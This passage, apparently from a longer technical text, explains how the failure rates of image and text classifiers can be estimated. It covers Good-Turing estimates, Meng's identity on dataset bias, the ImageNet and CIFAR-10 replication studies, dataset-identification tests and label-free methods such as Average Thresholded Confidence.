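Another limit is that the theorem counts picks without assigning them probabilities. Höltgen and Williamson note that giving every pick the same probability is an additional assumption. A tester can make it true by using a random number generator to pick from a complete log. Training on the past and predicting the future is also a possible pick, but an unusual one, because it puts all the July data on one side and all the January data on the other. Höltgen and Williamson accept that nobody can say how good predictions will be without some assumption about the future. Their approach mainly makes it harder to leave that assumption unstated.

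### How much has a sample missed?

A random sample can reveal something about inputs that nobody has seen or even named. I. J. Good developed a way to estimate their total probability from an idea of Alan Turing's, the codebreaker and computing pioneer. In *The Population Frequencies of Species and the Estimation of Population Parameters* (1953), he imagines a random sample of *N* animals in which *n*₁ species occur exactly once. The probability that the next animal belongs to a new species is then approximately

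$$\frac{n_1}{N}$$

To see why, we can remove one animal from the sample and treat it as the next to arrive. Its species is absent from the rest of the sample only if that species appeared only once in the full sample, which is true for *n*₁ of the *N* animals.

The University of Pennsylvania's *Statistical estimation for Large Numbers of Rare Events* includes a small simulation of this. A program draws 100 whole numbers at random from 1 to 1,000 and repeats this five times. Because the range is known, Good's estimate can be compared with the actual chance that the next number will be new.

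| Sample | Different numbers drawn | Numbers drawn once | Estimated chance of a new number | Actual chance | Estimated size of the range |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 93 | 86 | 86% | 90.7% | 664 |
| 2 | 98 | 96 | 96% | 90.2% | 2,450 |
| 3 | 96 | 92 | 92% | 90.4% | 1,200 |
| 4 | 92 | 84 | 84% | 90.8% | 575 |
| 5 | 95 | 90 | 90% | 90.5% | 950 |

The estimated chance of a new number is never off by more than seven percentage points. The estimated size of the range, which should be 1,000, varies from 575 to 2,450, even though that calculation correctly assumes that all the numbers are equally probable. The total probability of the unseen cases is thus much easier to estimate than their number, which helps when the possible inputs cannot be listed.

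The same method corrects the probabilities of the cases in the sample. As Gale and Sampson explain, someone who simply uses the frequencies in a sample gives every unseen species a probability of zero, and tends to overestimate the others. In the first Pennsylvania sample, each of the 86 numbers that came up once has a frequency of 1%, ten times its true probability. Good replaces the count *r* of a species with

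$$r^* = (r+1)\,\frac{n_{r+1}}{n_r}$$

where *n*ᵣ is the number of species that occur exactly *r* times. Seven numbers came up twice in that sample, so a count of 1 becomes 2 × 7/86, or about 0.16. The estimated probability falls to 0.16%, which is close to the true 0.1%.

The method has limited use for photographs because sensor noise makes practically every raw image unique. If each picture in a sample of a million occurs only once, the estimated chance that the next picture will be new is 100%. This is correct, but it doesn't show whether the model will recognise a dog in that picture. Short messages do repeat, so the estimate could usefully measure how much of the traffic to a delivery company's chatbot is new.

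Good assumes that someone has sorted the sample into species. For pictures, the engineer has to choose the categories, and the estimate depends on that choice. Suppose 1,000 random pictures of cats and dogs include 12 breeds and 700 individual animals that each occur only once. The estimated chance that the next picture shows something new is zero when sorting by species, 1.2% by breed and 70% by individual animal.

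With a sensible choice of kinds, the estimate can still give a rough upper limit. If 4% of all pictures show a known breed that the model gets wrong, and 1.2% show a new breed, the failure probability is at most about 5.2%, even if the model gets every new breed wrong. This limit requires that the sample is random and that the model does as well on later pictures of known breeds as it did on the sample. A labrador in deep snow would count as a known kind, even if the model handles it badly.

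### Ranges of distributions

An engineer who can't justify one input distribution can use a set of them and report the lowest and highest failure probability in the set. Statisticians call this imprecise probability. For example, Wiesbrock's classifier misclassifies 5% of cats and 15% of dogs. If the customer is sure only that dogs make up between 30% and 60% of the pictures, the failure probability is between 8% and 11%. A single figure would overstate what is known, and the range may be enough for the customer.

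The range is only as reliable as the engineer's reasons for leaving distributions out. In the exposure example, a set that includes all three scales gives a range from 9% to 91%. If the engineer leaves nothing out, the range for almost any model is 0% to 100%, because some distributions put all their probability on a picture the model gets right and others on a picture it gets wrong.

Engineers therefore often choose a reference distribution and include every distribution within a certain distance of it. One such distance is total variation, the largest difference between the probabilities that two distributions give to the same event. Model failure is an event, so if the model fails on 1% of inputs under the reference distribution, it fails on at most 6% under any distribution within a total variation of 0.05. The 0.05 needs its own justification, such as a reason to expect January's pictures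 to be that close to July's.

*An Epistemic Approach to the Formal Specification of Statistical Machine Learning* (Kawamoto, 2020) uses a different distance, the ∞-Wasserstein metric. It pairs the inputs in one dataset with those in another so that the largest change within any pair is as small as possible, and that largest change is the distance. The set then contains every dataset that can be made by changing each test picture by no more than a fixed amount. In the worst of these datasets, the model errs on every picture that an allowed change can make it get wrong. If a model errs on 10 of 1,000 test pictures, and small changes can make it err on another 240, the worst-case failure rate is 25%. This method does not require a list of possible pictures, but the result covers only those 1,000 pictures and slightly changed versions of them.

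### When someone chooses the inputs

An attacker is a harder case than an unknown street, because the attacker looks for inputs on which the model fails. One could include attacks in the ordinary calculation by assuming how often they occur. For example, if a model fails on one in 10,000 ordinary inputs, and one input in 1,000 is an attack that always succeeds, the overall failure probability is about 11 in 10,000. Nearly all of it comes from the assumed frequency of attacks. Past records are a poor guide to that frequency, because once an attack succeeds, others are more likely to repeat it.

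Kawamoto therefore gives the attacker's choice no probability. The model consists of "possible worlds", each of which is a dataset that the classifier might receive. Inputs have probabilities within a world, so a classifier can have an error rate there, but the worlds themselves have no probabilities. Kawamoto reasons that defenders usually have no prior knowledge of how malicious inputs are distributed and have to consider the worst case. A classifier is robust if it reaches the required performance in every world within the chosen distance of the test data.

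For example, a self-driving car's classifier might have to detect at least 90% of the pedestrians that a person can recognise, whatever small changes an attacker makes to the pictures. Kawamoto also considers a stronger requirement, that the classifier performs well in every possible world. Nobody could test this, because there are infinitely many worlds and no way to enumerate the inputs an attacker might invent.

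Even without probabilities for the attacker, the model starts from a set of possible inputs. Kawamoto assumes this set is finite but doesn't need to specify its members, because the proofs work for any finite set. One proof shows that a classifier that detects 90% of pedestrians under attack also detects at least 90% in the unaltered test pictures, since the attacker can choose to change nothing. The proof holds wherever the test pictures came from, but whether the 90% figure applies to a real road depends on their source.

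## What does a score on a fixed dataset say about inputs outside it?

A dataset seems to supply what is needed to calculate a failure probability. It is a finite list, so its inputs can all have equal weight, and annotators have given each one a correct answer. A model that gets 300 of 10,000 test pictures wrong has a failure probability of exactly 3% if it receives only those pictures, each equally often.

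A 3% error rate on a fixed test set is useful only if it also holds for pictures outside the set. Researchers usually assume that it does by treating the test set as a random sample from a wider population. With 10,000 pictures, the margin of error at 95% confidence would then be about 0.3 percentage points. That margin is valid only if the makers of the test set chose the pictures at random, and readers cannot tell from the test set alone whether they did.

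### How pictures get into a dataset

Goldman and Tsotsos describe the usual way to build an image dataset. Its makers choose the classes, such as cats and dogs, and often the number of pictures in each. They fill the classes with pictures from search engines or their own cameras, and annotators sort them. Survey researchers call this quota sampling, as when an interviewer has to question 50 men and 50 women but may choose which ones.

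A quota fixes the share of each class in a dataset, but collectors still choose the examples within a class by convenience. Search engines rank some photographs of dogs above others, photographers may prefer sunny days, and people pose when they notice the camera. A dataset collected from the internet also leaves out any photograph that nobody has put online.

Quota samples can be accurate if selection within each class is close to random and a reliable outside source gives the size of each class. Early comparisons in survey research found that quota samples agreed well with random ones, but Goldman and Tsotsos report that many people in the random samples had not responded. When later researchers achieved higher response rates, the two kinds of sample diverged. These findings are about surveys of people, so they don't show how inaccurate an image dataset is.

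### Meng's identity

In 2018 the statistician Xiao-Li Meng published a formula for the error of a sample, whether random or not, and Goldman and Tsotsos apply it to image datasets. Suppose the input universe contains *N* pictures and the dataset contains *n* of them. The model is right on a share *p̄* of the universe and a share *p̂* of the dataset. The gap between these two figures is

$$\hat p-\bar p=\rho\,\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{n}}\;\sigma$$

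Here σ is the standard deviation of the model's results across the universe, scored as 1 for a correct answer and 0 for an error, so it equals √(*p̄*(1 − *p̄*)). ρ is the correlation between inclusion in the dataset and a correct answer, and it is positive if the model does better on the pictures in the dataset than on the others.

The formula follows from the definition of a correlation. The share of the universe that is both in the dataset and correct is (*n*/*N*)*p̂*. If inclusion were uncorrelated with correctness, this share would be (*n*/*N*)*p̄*. The difference between the two shares is the covariance of inclusion and correctness. Dividing it by σ and by the standard deviation of inclusion, √((*n*/*N*)(1 − *n*/*N*)), gives ρ, and solving for *p̂* − *p̄* gives Meng's identity.

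For example, if a model gets eight of the ten pictures in a universe right, and the dataset consists of five of those eight, the score is 100% and the true accuracy is 80%, a difference of 0.2. The square root is 1 and σ is 0.4, so ρ is 0.2/0.4 = 0.5.

Goldman and Tsotsos consider a dataset that contains half of all possible pictures. They assume a correlation of 0.1, which social scientists regard as small, and set σ to 1/2, its highest possible value. The gap is then 0.1 × 1 × 0.5, or five percentage points. A random sample of 100 pictures has a standard error of 0.5/√100, which is also five points, so the dataset gives an estimate no more accurate than 100 random pictures would. In a universe of 10²⁰ pictures, the dataset would contain 5 × 10¹⁹. Goldman and Tsotsos conclude that no dataset will ever be large enough to make up for biased selection.

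### Does the example apply to real datasets?

A correlation of 0.1 is impossible for any dataset that people could actually collect from such a universe. If σ is 1/2, the model is right on exactly half of the universe, so its score on a dataset can be off by at most 50 points. According to Meng's identity, the correlation then cannot exceed

$$\sqrt{\frac{n}{N-n}}$$

A correlation of 0.1 therefore requires a dataset that contains at least one in every 101 pictures in the universe. If the dataset has a billion pictures out of 10²⁰, the correlation can be at most about 0.000003.

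Goldman and Tsotsos give the same limit in squared form. They use it to show that the mean squared error is at most about 1/4 for any dataset smaller than half the universe, however many pictures it contains. The square root of 1/4 is 50 percentage points, so this bound rules out nothing. Random samples satisfy the same bound, yet their error shrinks as they grow, so the bound does not support Goldman and Tsotsos's inference that testing on more pictures will not reduce the error. Nobody has measured the correlation, so for small datasets the argument shows only that the error could be large.

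Even a very small correlation can make a score much less accurate. With a billion pictures out of 10²⁰, a correlation of one in ten million puts the score off by 1.6 points, about the error expected from a random sample of 1,000. Goldman and Tsotsos also cite a survey of vaccine uptake in the United States that covered 250,000 people but was no more accurate than a random sample of ten. Researchers can make such a comparison only if they have the true figure from another source, because they can't calculate the correlation from the sample alone.

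The size of the universe, which played no part in the rule of three, hardly affects the precision of a random sample either. The standard error is

$$\frac{\sigma}{\sqrt n}\,\sqrt{\frac{N-n}{N-1}}$$

With 10,000 pictures and σ = 1/2, the standard error is 0.35 percentage points for a universe of 20,000 pictures and 0.50 points for a universe of one million or 10²⁰. The obstacle to generalizing from the dataset is therefore how its pictures were selected, not how large the universe is.

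Goldman and Tsotsos limit their argument to uses where someone must show that the failure rate is below a given threshold. For these uses, they advise examining how a model reaches its decisions rather than relying on its accuracy.

### A precise wrong answer

A large dataset can make a wrong error rate look reliable. Suppose 10% of the pictures a system receives in use are hard, perhaps because they are dark or blurred, but only 1% of those in the dataset are. If the model gets 50% of hard pictures and 1% of easy ones wrong, its expected error rate is about 1.5% on the dataset but 5.9% in use. Adding more pictures in the same proportions makes the 1.5% estimate more precise but doesn't bring it closer to 5.9%.

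$$\text{In the dataset: } 0.01\times 0.50+0.99\times 0.01=1.49\%$$

$$\text{In use: } 0.10\times 0.50+0.90\times 0.01=5.9\%$$

With a million pictures, the usual formula gives a margin of error of about 0.02 points around the estimate of 1.49%, but the true rate is four times as high. If the makers collect another nine million pictures in the same way, the margin shrinks to less than 0.01 points and the estimate stays at about 1.49%. That estimate is 4.4 points too low, and a random sample of only 29 pictures would have a standard error of the same size.

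In this example, an easy picture is 11 times as likely as a hard one to get into the dataset, which is a strong bias. But in a universe of 10²⁰ pictures, Meng's correlation would be only about 2 × 10⁻⁸. The ratio is easier to interpret and doesn't depend on the unknown size of the universe.

If an outside source gives the 10%, an engineer can reweight the results as in the cat and dog example and get 5.9%. Survey researchers call this post-stratification. Goldman and Tsotsos doubt that a suitable source, such as a census or a good random sample, exists for most image tasks.

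Goldman and Tsotsos expect scores to be too optimistic because models usually do worse on pictures from outside their own dataset. But a team that deliberately collects difficult pictures may report a higher failure rate than customers will experience.

### All the X-rays from one hospital

Goldman and Tsotsos make an exception for places where someone can collect the system's actual inputs. Their example is every X-ray taken in one hospital over a year. If the hospital's X-rays change little from year to year, this set can serve as a random sample of the ones the system will receive there. Applying the result to nearby hospitals requires assuming that their X-rays follow the same distribution.

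This exception covers many systems that already receive a steady stream of inputs, such as the street camera. If the record of a year's inputs is complete, no search engine or photographer has favoured easy pictures, but a new scanner could still make the next year's inputs different.

### Rebuilding two test sets

Even without the true distribution, researchers can examine the effect of selection by building a dataset twice. Recht, Roelofs and colleagues did this for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, a set of small pictures in ten classes, in *Do ImageNet Classifiers Generalize to ImageNet?* (2019).

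For CIFAR-10, the researchers went back to the larger collection that the original pictures came from. Students had labelled the originals, but this time two of the researchers did the labelling, producing a set of 2,000 new pictures. For ImageNet, they searched the photo-sharing site Flickr for pictures uploaded in a similar period to the originals. They paid workers on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks, to pick the pictures that matched each label, and then chose ten for each of 1,000 classes.

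Every model did worse on the new pictures. Accuracy fell by 3 to 15 percentage points on CIFAR-10 and by 11 to 14 points on ImageNet. The best ImageNet model's accuracy fell from 82.9% to 72.2%. Recht and colleagues compare the drop on ImageNet to about five years of progress.

They divide the change in a model's error rate into three parts:

$$L_S-L_{S'}=(L_S-L_D)+(L_D-L_{D'})+(L_{D'}-L_{S'})$$

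*L* is an error rate, *S* and *S′* are the old and new test sets, and *D* and *D′* are the distributions they were drawn from. The difference between the error rates on *D′* and *S′* comes from random sampling. With 10,000 pictures, it is at most about one percentage point at 95% confidence and two at 99.99%, which is too small to explain the drop in accuracy.

The difference between *S* and *D* arises because researchers had tuned their models on the same test pictures for years, which can raise a score without making a model better at recognising new pictures. Each point of improvement on the old test set came with about 1.1 points on the new one for ImageNet and 1.7 points for CIFAR-10, and the ranking of the models hardly changed. If tuning were the main cause of the lower scores on the new pictures, later models should have lost more of their advantage there. Recht and colleagues can't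 rule out that tuning lowered all the new scores by the same amount, but they consider a difference between *D* and *D′* the most likely explanation.

The nearly unchanged ranking is good evidence that benchmarks are useful. Someone could have relied on the old test set to choose the better of two image classifiers, but not to promise a customer an error rate of 17%.

### Three rules for choosing pictures

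Recht and colleagues also tried different rules for choosing from the same Flickr pictures. Each picture had a selection frequency, the share of workers who picked it as an example of its class. The researchers removed wrongly labelled pictures by hand, so the rules differed only in how clear a picture had to be to the workers.

| Rule for choosing ten pictures per class | Average selection frequency | Average change in accuracy from the original test set |
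|---|---|---|
| Match the frequencies in the original test set | 73% | −11.8 points |
| Choose from those with at least 70% | 85% | −3.2 points |
| Take those with the highest frequency | 93% | +2.1 points |

The three resulting test sets have the same source and classes, and their labels are correct, yet average accuracy varies by 14 points between them, about as much as it varies across nearly all the neural networks in the study. A buyer who saw only the scores could mistake a change of rule for several years of progress. The drops of 11 to 14 points come from the first rule, which was the closest to the original.

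### Why the matched pictures were harder

Engstrom, Ilyas and colleagues (2020) found in *Identifying Statistical Bias in Dataset Replication* that matching the selection frequencies had failed to make the old and new pictures equally clear, because ten or so workers per picture give only a rough estimate of each frequency.

They illustrate the problem with two piles of coins. Every coin in pile A always lands heads, and every coin in pile B is fair. Someone flips each coin ten times, then removes from pile B any coin that landed tails, so that its results match pile A's. About one fair coin in 1,024 remains. The recorded flips can't distinguish these coins from those in pile A, but another ten flips would.

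The Flickr pictures correspond to pile B. Many of them were unclear, while the original ImageNet pictures had already passed a filter. A new picture with a high measured frequency was therefore more likely to have been lucky with its workers than an original picture with the same frequency. In a simplified model of the process, with *n* workers per picture, a share

$$\frac{n}{n+\alpha+\beta}$$

of the matched pictures has the intended distribution of clarity, and the rest has the distribution of the unfiltered pool, which α and β describe. With the illustrative values α = β = 2, ten workers get 71% of the way to the intended distribution, and 40 workers get 91% of the way.

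Engstrom and colleagues then showed each picture to 40 new workers. The average selection frequency was 85.2% for the original pictures and 80.7% for the new ones, whereas Recht and colleagues had measured 71% and 73%. Both figures probably rose because Engstrom and colleagues recruited and screened workers differently. But both sets went through the same new procedure, so the 4.5-point gap between them indicates that the new pictures were less clear.

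Finally, they estimated how the models would have done if the true frequencies had matched. Reweighting by the new measurements reduces the average drop from 11.7 to 5.7 points. Measurements from forty workers are still somewhat noisy, and a standard correction for the noise brings the drop to 4.6 points. Their preferred figure, 3.6 points plus or minus 1.5, comes from a fitted model of the true frequencies and depends on the form of that model. Under all three methods, the clarity of the pictures accounts for at least half of the drop.

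This reanalysis weakens the claim that classifiers fail on any pictures outside their own test set, because they keep most of their score when the new pictures are about as clear as the old ones. It also shows how hard it is to reproduce a distribution on purpose. Recht and colleagues had good documentation, chose the right property to control and measured it, yet a hidden difference in that property still lowered the score by roughly eight points. Nobody removes a street camera's unclear pictures before the model receives them, so the camera's pictures could easily differ more from ImageNet's than the new test set did.

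### Can a program tell which dataset a picture came from?

If two datasets were random samples of the same population, no program could do better than chance at telling which one a new picture came from. In 2011 Antonio Torralba and Alexei Efros tested this in "Name That Dataset" by training a classifier to identify which of 12 datasets a picture came from. It did far better than chance.

Later datasets were much larger and more varied. In *A Decade's Battle on Dataset Bias*, Liu and He (2024) repeated the test on three of them: YFCC (Flickr photographs), CC (captioned pictures from the internet) and DataComp (pictures from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages). They trained a neural network on a million pictures from each. It named the right dataset for 84.7% of new pictures, compared with 33.3% for guessing. Twenty machine learning researchers, with unlimited time to look through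 labelled examples, averaged 45.4%.

As a control, Liu and He split a single dataset at random into three parts and trained a network to identify which part each picture came from. The network could memorise the training pictures if there were not too many, but its accuracy on new pictures stayed at about 33%, the level of chance. Real datasets would give the same result if they were random samples of the same population.

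The score of 84.7% implies that no two of the three collections are random samples of the same population. If any two had the same distribution, a program could at best recognise every picture from the third and guess between the other two, which would give it 66.7%. At most one collection can therefore be a random sample of whatever population an engineer has in mind.

### Content or file size?

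The test doesn't show what the differences are. Liu and He blurred the pictures, added noise and changed the colours, and the network still scored between 75% and 81%. They concluded that it used more than technical traces. Saleknia and Sabokrou (2026), in *What Are We Really Measuring?*, argue that these changes did not remove an important trace. The collections contain pictures of different original sizes, and shrinking them to the same size leaves faint patterns that depend on the original size.

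To test this, Saleknia and Sabokrou generated textures that depict nothing. They gave 1,000 of them, each 100 by 100 pixels, to a network trained to tell the three collections apart. It assigned 808 to DataComp, where pictures of that size are common. They also trained networks only on the difference between each picture and a copy that they had shrunk and enlarged again. These networks scored about 89%, compared with 85% for networks given the pictures themselves.

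They then tried to measure content alone. They used an existing model, trained to recognise similar pictures regardless of size or cropping, to describe each picture. A standard procedure then sorted the descriptions into three groups without using any information about where the pictures came from. With the groups matched to the collections as well as possible, 47% of the pictures were in the right group. As a check, they applied the same method to pictures and artificially sharpened copies. It could not tell them apart, although a trained network could 95% of the time. Some differences in content remained. People and indoor scenes were typical of CC, product pictures of DataComp, and outdoor views of YFCC.

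Saleknia and Sabokrou show convincingly that 84.7% overstates the difference in content. But their low figure doesn't make the collections interchangeable for estimating failures. Suppose two datasets of equal size contain 10% and 1% hard pictures and are otherwise alike. A program that sorts perfectly by difficulty would identify the right dataset for only (10% + 99%)/2 = 54.5% of the pictures, barely better than guessing. Yet the model in the earlier example would err on 5.9% of one dataset and 1.49% of the other. The size of a picture may also affect whether a model recognises it, so a trace unrelated to content can still matter for estimating failures.

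### Text from the same archive

Text datasets provide a stricter test because several of them start from the same source. *Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (Mansour and Heckel, 2024) compared collections used to train language models. C4, RefinedWeb and FineWeb all come from Common Crawl, and their makers removed duplicates and poor-quality pages in similar ways. A small language model trained to tell the three apart still identified the right collection for 74.8% of new texts. This is again above 66.7%, so each of the three differs from the other two.

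When choosing between only C4 and FineWeb, the classifier was right 88% of the time, while two machine learning researchers averaged 63% on 100 texts. If the two collections were equally represented, that accuracy means the classifier answered "C4" 76 percentage points more often for texts from C4 than for texts from FineWeb. The total variation distance between the collections is therefore at least 0.76. A guarantee that allows for a shift that large would permit almost any failure rate.

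As with pictures, part of the difference is technical. When Mansour and Heckel removed line breaks, list markers and similar formatting, accuracy fell from 87% to 72%. It fell to 66% when another language model rewrote the texts with instructions to avoid most formatting. The remaining differences are in vocabulary and subject matter.

Mansour and Heckel also tested whether the differences affect how well a language model works. They trained small models on one collection each and measured their perplexity on unseen texts. Perplexity describes how uncertain a model is about the next token, and lower values are better. On RefinedWeb texts, the model trained on RefinedWeb had a perplexity of 35.1 and the one trained on C4 had 46.1. On C4 texts, the C4 model had 30.5 and the RefinedWeb model had 34.2. A model trained on an equal mixture of seven collections came second on each of them and first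 on two outside benchmarks.

These models had only 160 million parameters, so the gaps may differ for larger ones. But the C4 model's good result on unseen C4 texts didn't show that it would fall so far behind on RefinedWeb, even though both collections come from the same archive.

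## Why are errors on new inputs hard to predict?

Once a system is in use, its operator usually has many new inputs but no correct answers for them. For example, people can label only a tiny fraction of the pictures from the street camera in Berlin. The operator would therefore like to predict the model's errors from the unlabelled pictures and an old labelled test set.

### Three kinds of prediction

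The operator may want to know the overall error rate, which pictures the model probably gets wrong, or how much to trust each answer. Each prediction needs a different assumption about the new inputs.

Most classifiers give a confidence with every label. The confidence is calibrated if it matches the share of correct answers. For example, of the pictures labeled with 95% confidence, 95% should be labeled correctly. Suppose a model is calibrated on the old test set of 1,000 pictures, where it labels 800 with 95% confidence and 200 with 60% confidence. It should make 40 errors in the first group and 80 in the second, for an error rate of 12%.

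On a new street, the model gives 500 pictures a confidence of 95% and another 500 a confidence of 60%. If it is still calibrated, it makes 225 errors. If it is now right about only 85% of the higher-confidence pictures, it makes 275 errors, and the operator cannot tell which is the case without labels.

The predicted error rate is five points too low in this case, but confidence still helps flag errors. Checking only the 500 low-confidence pictures finds 200 of the 275 errors. Flagging works as long as errors remain more common at low confidence, whereas calibration requires the share of correct answers at every confidence level to stay the same. A calibrated model's average confidence equals its accuracy, so it also gives the overall error rate. An estimate of the overall rate can be right without calibration, since too much confidence in some pictures may offset too little in others.

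### Two explanations for the same pictures

Garg, Balakrishnan and colleagues (2022) prove in *Leveraging Unlabeled Data to Predict Out-of-Distribution Performance* that, without further assumptions, unlabelled inputs are not enough to determine a model's overall error rate on them. This is true even if we know the old distribution completely, including the correct answers, and exactly how often each new input occurs.

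A very crude classifier shows why. It answers "dog" for every outdoor picture and "cat" for every indoor one. It gets 28 of 100 old labelled pictures wrong, and 60 of those 100 are indoors and 40 outdoors. Of 100 new unlabelled pictures, 50 are indoors and 50 outdoors. The change in proportions has at least two explanations.

| Pictures | Cats indoors | Dogs indoors | Cats outdoors | Dogs outdoors | Errors |
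|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Old, with labels | 36 | 24 | 4 | 36 | 28 |
| New, if people take more pictures outdoors | 30 | 20 | 5 | 45 | 25 |
| New, if more of the animals are dogs | 18 | 32 | 2 | 48 | 34 |

In the first explanation, dogs still make up 40% of indoor pictures and 90% of outdoor ones. In the second, 10% of cats and 60% of dogs are still outdoors, but dogs now make up 80% of the animals. The classifier has improved under one explanation and got worse under the other. A million more unlabelled pictures would only confirm that half are outdoors, which is true under both explanations.

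Garg and colleagues construct such a case for any two possibilities that give the same inputs different chances of having label 1 rather than label 0. Their classifier outputs 0 wherever label 1 is more probable under the first possibility than under the second, and 1 wherever it is less probable. On every input where the two possibilities differ, the classifier is more likely to be wrong under the first, so its overall error rate is also higher under the first. A method that uses only the inputs must give the same estimate under both possibilities, so it is wrong under at least one.

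The theorem shows that a good estimate depends on an assumption that the unlabelled inputs cannot confirm. It does not show that every estimate is bad, because the proof uses a classifier chosen to have different error rates in the two possibilities, and another classifier might have the same error rate in both.

Labelling 50 randomly chosen new indoor pictures would usually show which explanation is closer to the truth, because dogs make up 40% of these pictures in one explanation and 64% in the other. Garg and colleagues consider only cases without such labels, because collecting them is slow and expensive, especially if the inputs keep changing.

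### When a dog is always a dog

Statisticians call the first explanation covariate shift, where the frequencies of the inputs change but the chance that a given input has a given label does not. The second is label shift, where the frequencies of the labels change but the frequencies of the inputs within each class do not.

Covariate shift seems a safe assumption for clear photographs, because a picture of a dog shows a dog on any street. An engineer who accepts it can calculate the new error rate by reweighting the old results:

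$$\text{new error rate}=\sum_x p_{\text{old}}(x)\,\frac{p_{\text{new}}(x)}{p_{\text{old}}(x)}\,e(x)$$

Here *e*(*x*) is the model's chance of being wrong about the input *x*. The ratio gives more weight to inputs that have become more common. But calculating it for whole photographs requires both input distributions, which nobody knows. The formula also fails if some new pictures could not have occurred under the old distribution, since the old results contain no information about them.

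Engineers therefore reweight simpler descriptions of the pictures, such as the lighting or the model's confidence. This assumes that the relationship between description and label stays the same on new pictures, which is much less safe than assuming it for the full pictures. For example, the share of dogs among indoor pictures can change even if the correct label for each picture does not. Garg and colleagues show that reweighting still works if the simpler description contains all the information needed to predict the label, but finding such a description is close to solving the original recognition task.

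*Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026) reports that this assumption remains common in methods for estimating performance without labels, and that researchers have mostly studied these methods under strong assumptions about where a change comes from. The paper attempts to handle population changes and data quality problems together, as when a camera photographs a new mix of animals through a dirty lens.

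### Counting low-confidence answers

Garg and colleagues propose a method for estimating a model's error rate on new inputs, called Average Thresholded Confidence (ATC). If a model gets 8% of the old test pictures wrong, an engineer sets a confidence threshold so that 8% of its answers on those pictures fall below it. If 15% of its answers on new pictures fall below the same threshold, the estimated error rate on the new pictures is 15%.

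ATC works if there are as many correct answers below the threshold as errors above it, so the answers below the threshold don't all have to be wrong. A numerical version of a model that Garg and colleagues analyse shows when this balance lasts.

Suppose a classifier uses two clues to decide which of two animals is in a picture. The reliable clue always points to the correct animal, and its strength is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 10. The unreliable clue has a strength of 4 and points to the wrong animal in 10% of pictures. The classifier picks the animal with the greater total clue strength, and its confidence grows with the difference between the two totals. It is wrong only when the unreliable clue points to the wrong animal and the reliable clue is weaker than 4, which happens in 4% of pictures.

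A threshold at a difference of 2 also has 4% of pictures below it, those where the unreliable clue is wrong and the reliable one is between 2 and 6. If the unreliable clue becomes wrong in half of all pictures, both the true error rate and the estimate rise to 20%. ATC's estimate is exactly right here, although the same threshold would be mediocre at flagging individual mistakes, because half of the answers below it are correct and half of the errors are above it.

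Suppose instead that the animals are further away, so that the reliable clue never exceeds 5. If the unreliable clue is wrong in 10% of pictures, the true error rate is 8% but the estimate is only 6%, and an operator looking only at confidence would have no warning of this. Garg and colleagues also find that ATC overestimates accuracy when the range of the reliable feature shrinks.

Real datasets show a similar pattern. The table compares ATC with using the model's average confidence as the estimate of its accuracy. It shows the average difference between estimated and true accuracy, in percentage points, after Garg and colleagues recalibrated the models on old data.

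| New inputs | ATC | Average confidence |
|---|---|---|
| ImageNet, naturally different pictures | 0.8 | 6.0 |
| ImageNet, artificially corrupted pictures | 4.9 | 8.5 |
| Amazon reviews | 1.6 | 2.4 |
| Satellite images | 2.7 | 12.8 |
| Living-17, familiar kinds of living things | 4.2 | 10.5 |
| Living-17, new kinds | 11.4 | 26.1 |
| Nonliving-26, familiar kinds of objects | 10.3 | 16.1 |
| Nonliving-26, new kinds | 18.3 | 29.9 |

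ATC is clearly the better method in these tests, and some of its estimates are very close. But its errors grow when a class includes kinds that were absent from training, such as new breeds for a dog classifier. The recalibration also has limited effect on new inputs. For the naturally different ImageNet pictures, it reduced the average-confidence method's error from 18.1 to 6.0 points, which still leaves the model noticeably miscalibrated.

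An error of 0.8 percentage points may be small enough for deciding whether to retrain a model, but it is 80 times the strictest per-use limit in the safety table, which is one failure in 10,000.

### Other sources of evidence

A second model can provide information that confidence does not. Garg and colleagues tested a method that trains two models on the same data with different random choices and estimates the error rate as the share of new inputs on which they disagree. The estimate was off by 6.2 points on the naturally different ImageNet pictures and by 17.9 on the Amazon reviews. The method misses mistakes that both models have learned, because they agree on the same wrong answer.

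Disagreement between two classifiers sets a minimum on their combined error rate, without any assumption about the input distribution. If they label 30% of the pictures differently, at least one of them is wrong on each of those pictures. Their error rates therefore add up to at least 30%, so at least one of them has an error rate of 15% or more. Agreement sets no maximum, however high it is, so unlabelled inputs can prove that at least one of the classifiers makes errors but not that both are reliable.

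*Bridging Domain Expertise and Generalization for Performance Estimation* (2026) describes how confidence may stop tracking accuracy, and how agreement may rise while predictions are consistently wrong. Its method, FRAP, adds the predictions of a foundation model, a large model trained on broad data. FRAP generally did better than the methods it was compared with. The foundation model may well recognise things the original model has never seen, although the two could still make the same mistakes.

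*Learning to Evaluate* (2026) trains an evaluator to predict a new model's accuracy on unlabelled data. The evaluator learns from examples, each of which pairs a description of the shift between a model's training data and a labelled test set with the model's accuracy on that test set. This replaces an explicit assumption about the shift with a collection of past shifts, but as with any dataset, someone still has to decide whether the next shift resembles those in the collection.

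Radar offers a narrower test because the system has a limited task in surroundings that change over time. *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) compares average confidence with a method called POT, which uses the label frequencies in the training data as a reference. Most of POT's estimates are within ten percentage points of the true error rate, and they are less sensitive than average confidence to changes in the detector's predicted labels. This is useful for noticing a serious decline in performance, but far too coarse to show that failures are rare.

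### Accuracy on the line

The error rate is hard to estimate, but the ranking of models is often predictable, as it was on the rebuilt ImageNet and CIFAR-10 test sets. *Accuracy on the Line* (Miller, Taori and colleagues, 2021) looked for the same pattern elsewhere, using more than 3,000 trained models.

They plotted each model's accuracy on old and new inputs, after stretching both scales with the probit function Φ⁻¹. This function converts a percentage into a position on the standard bell curve, so that 50% becomes 0 and 95% becomes about 1.64. The points then often lie close to a straight line:

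$$\Phi^{-1}(\text{new accuracy})\approx a\,\Phi^{-1}(\text{old accuracy})+b$$

R² measures the fit and is 1 for a perfect line. It was 0.996 for 219 models on the rebuilt ImageNet test set and 0.984 for 162 models on satellite images from later years. Different architectures, training times and amounts of training data moved models along the line but rarely off it.

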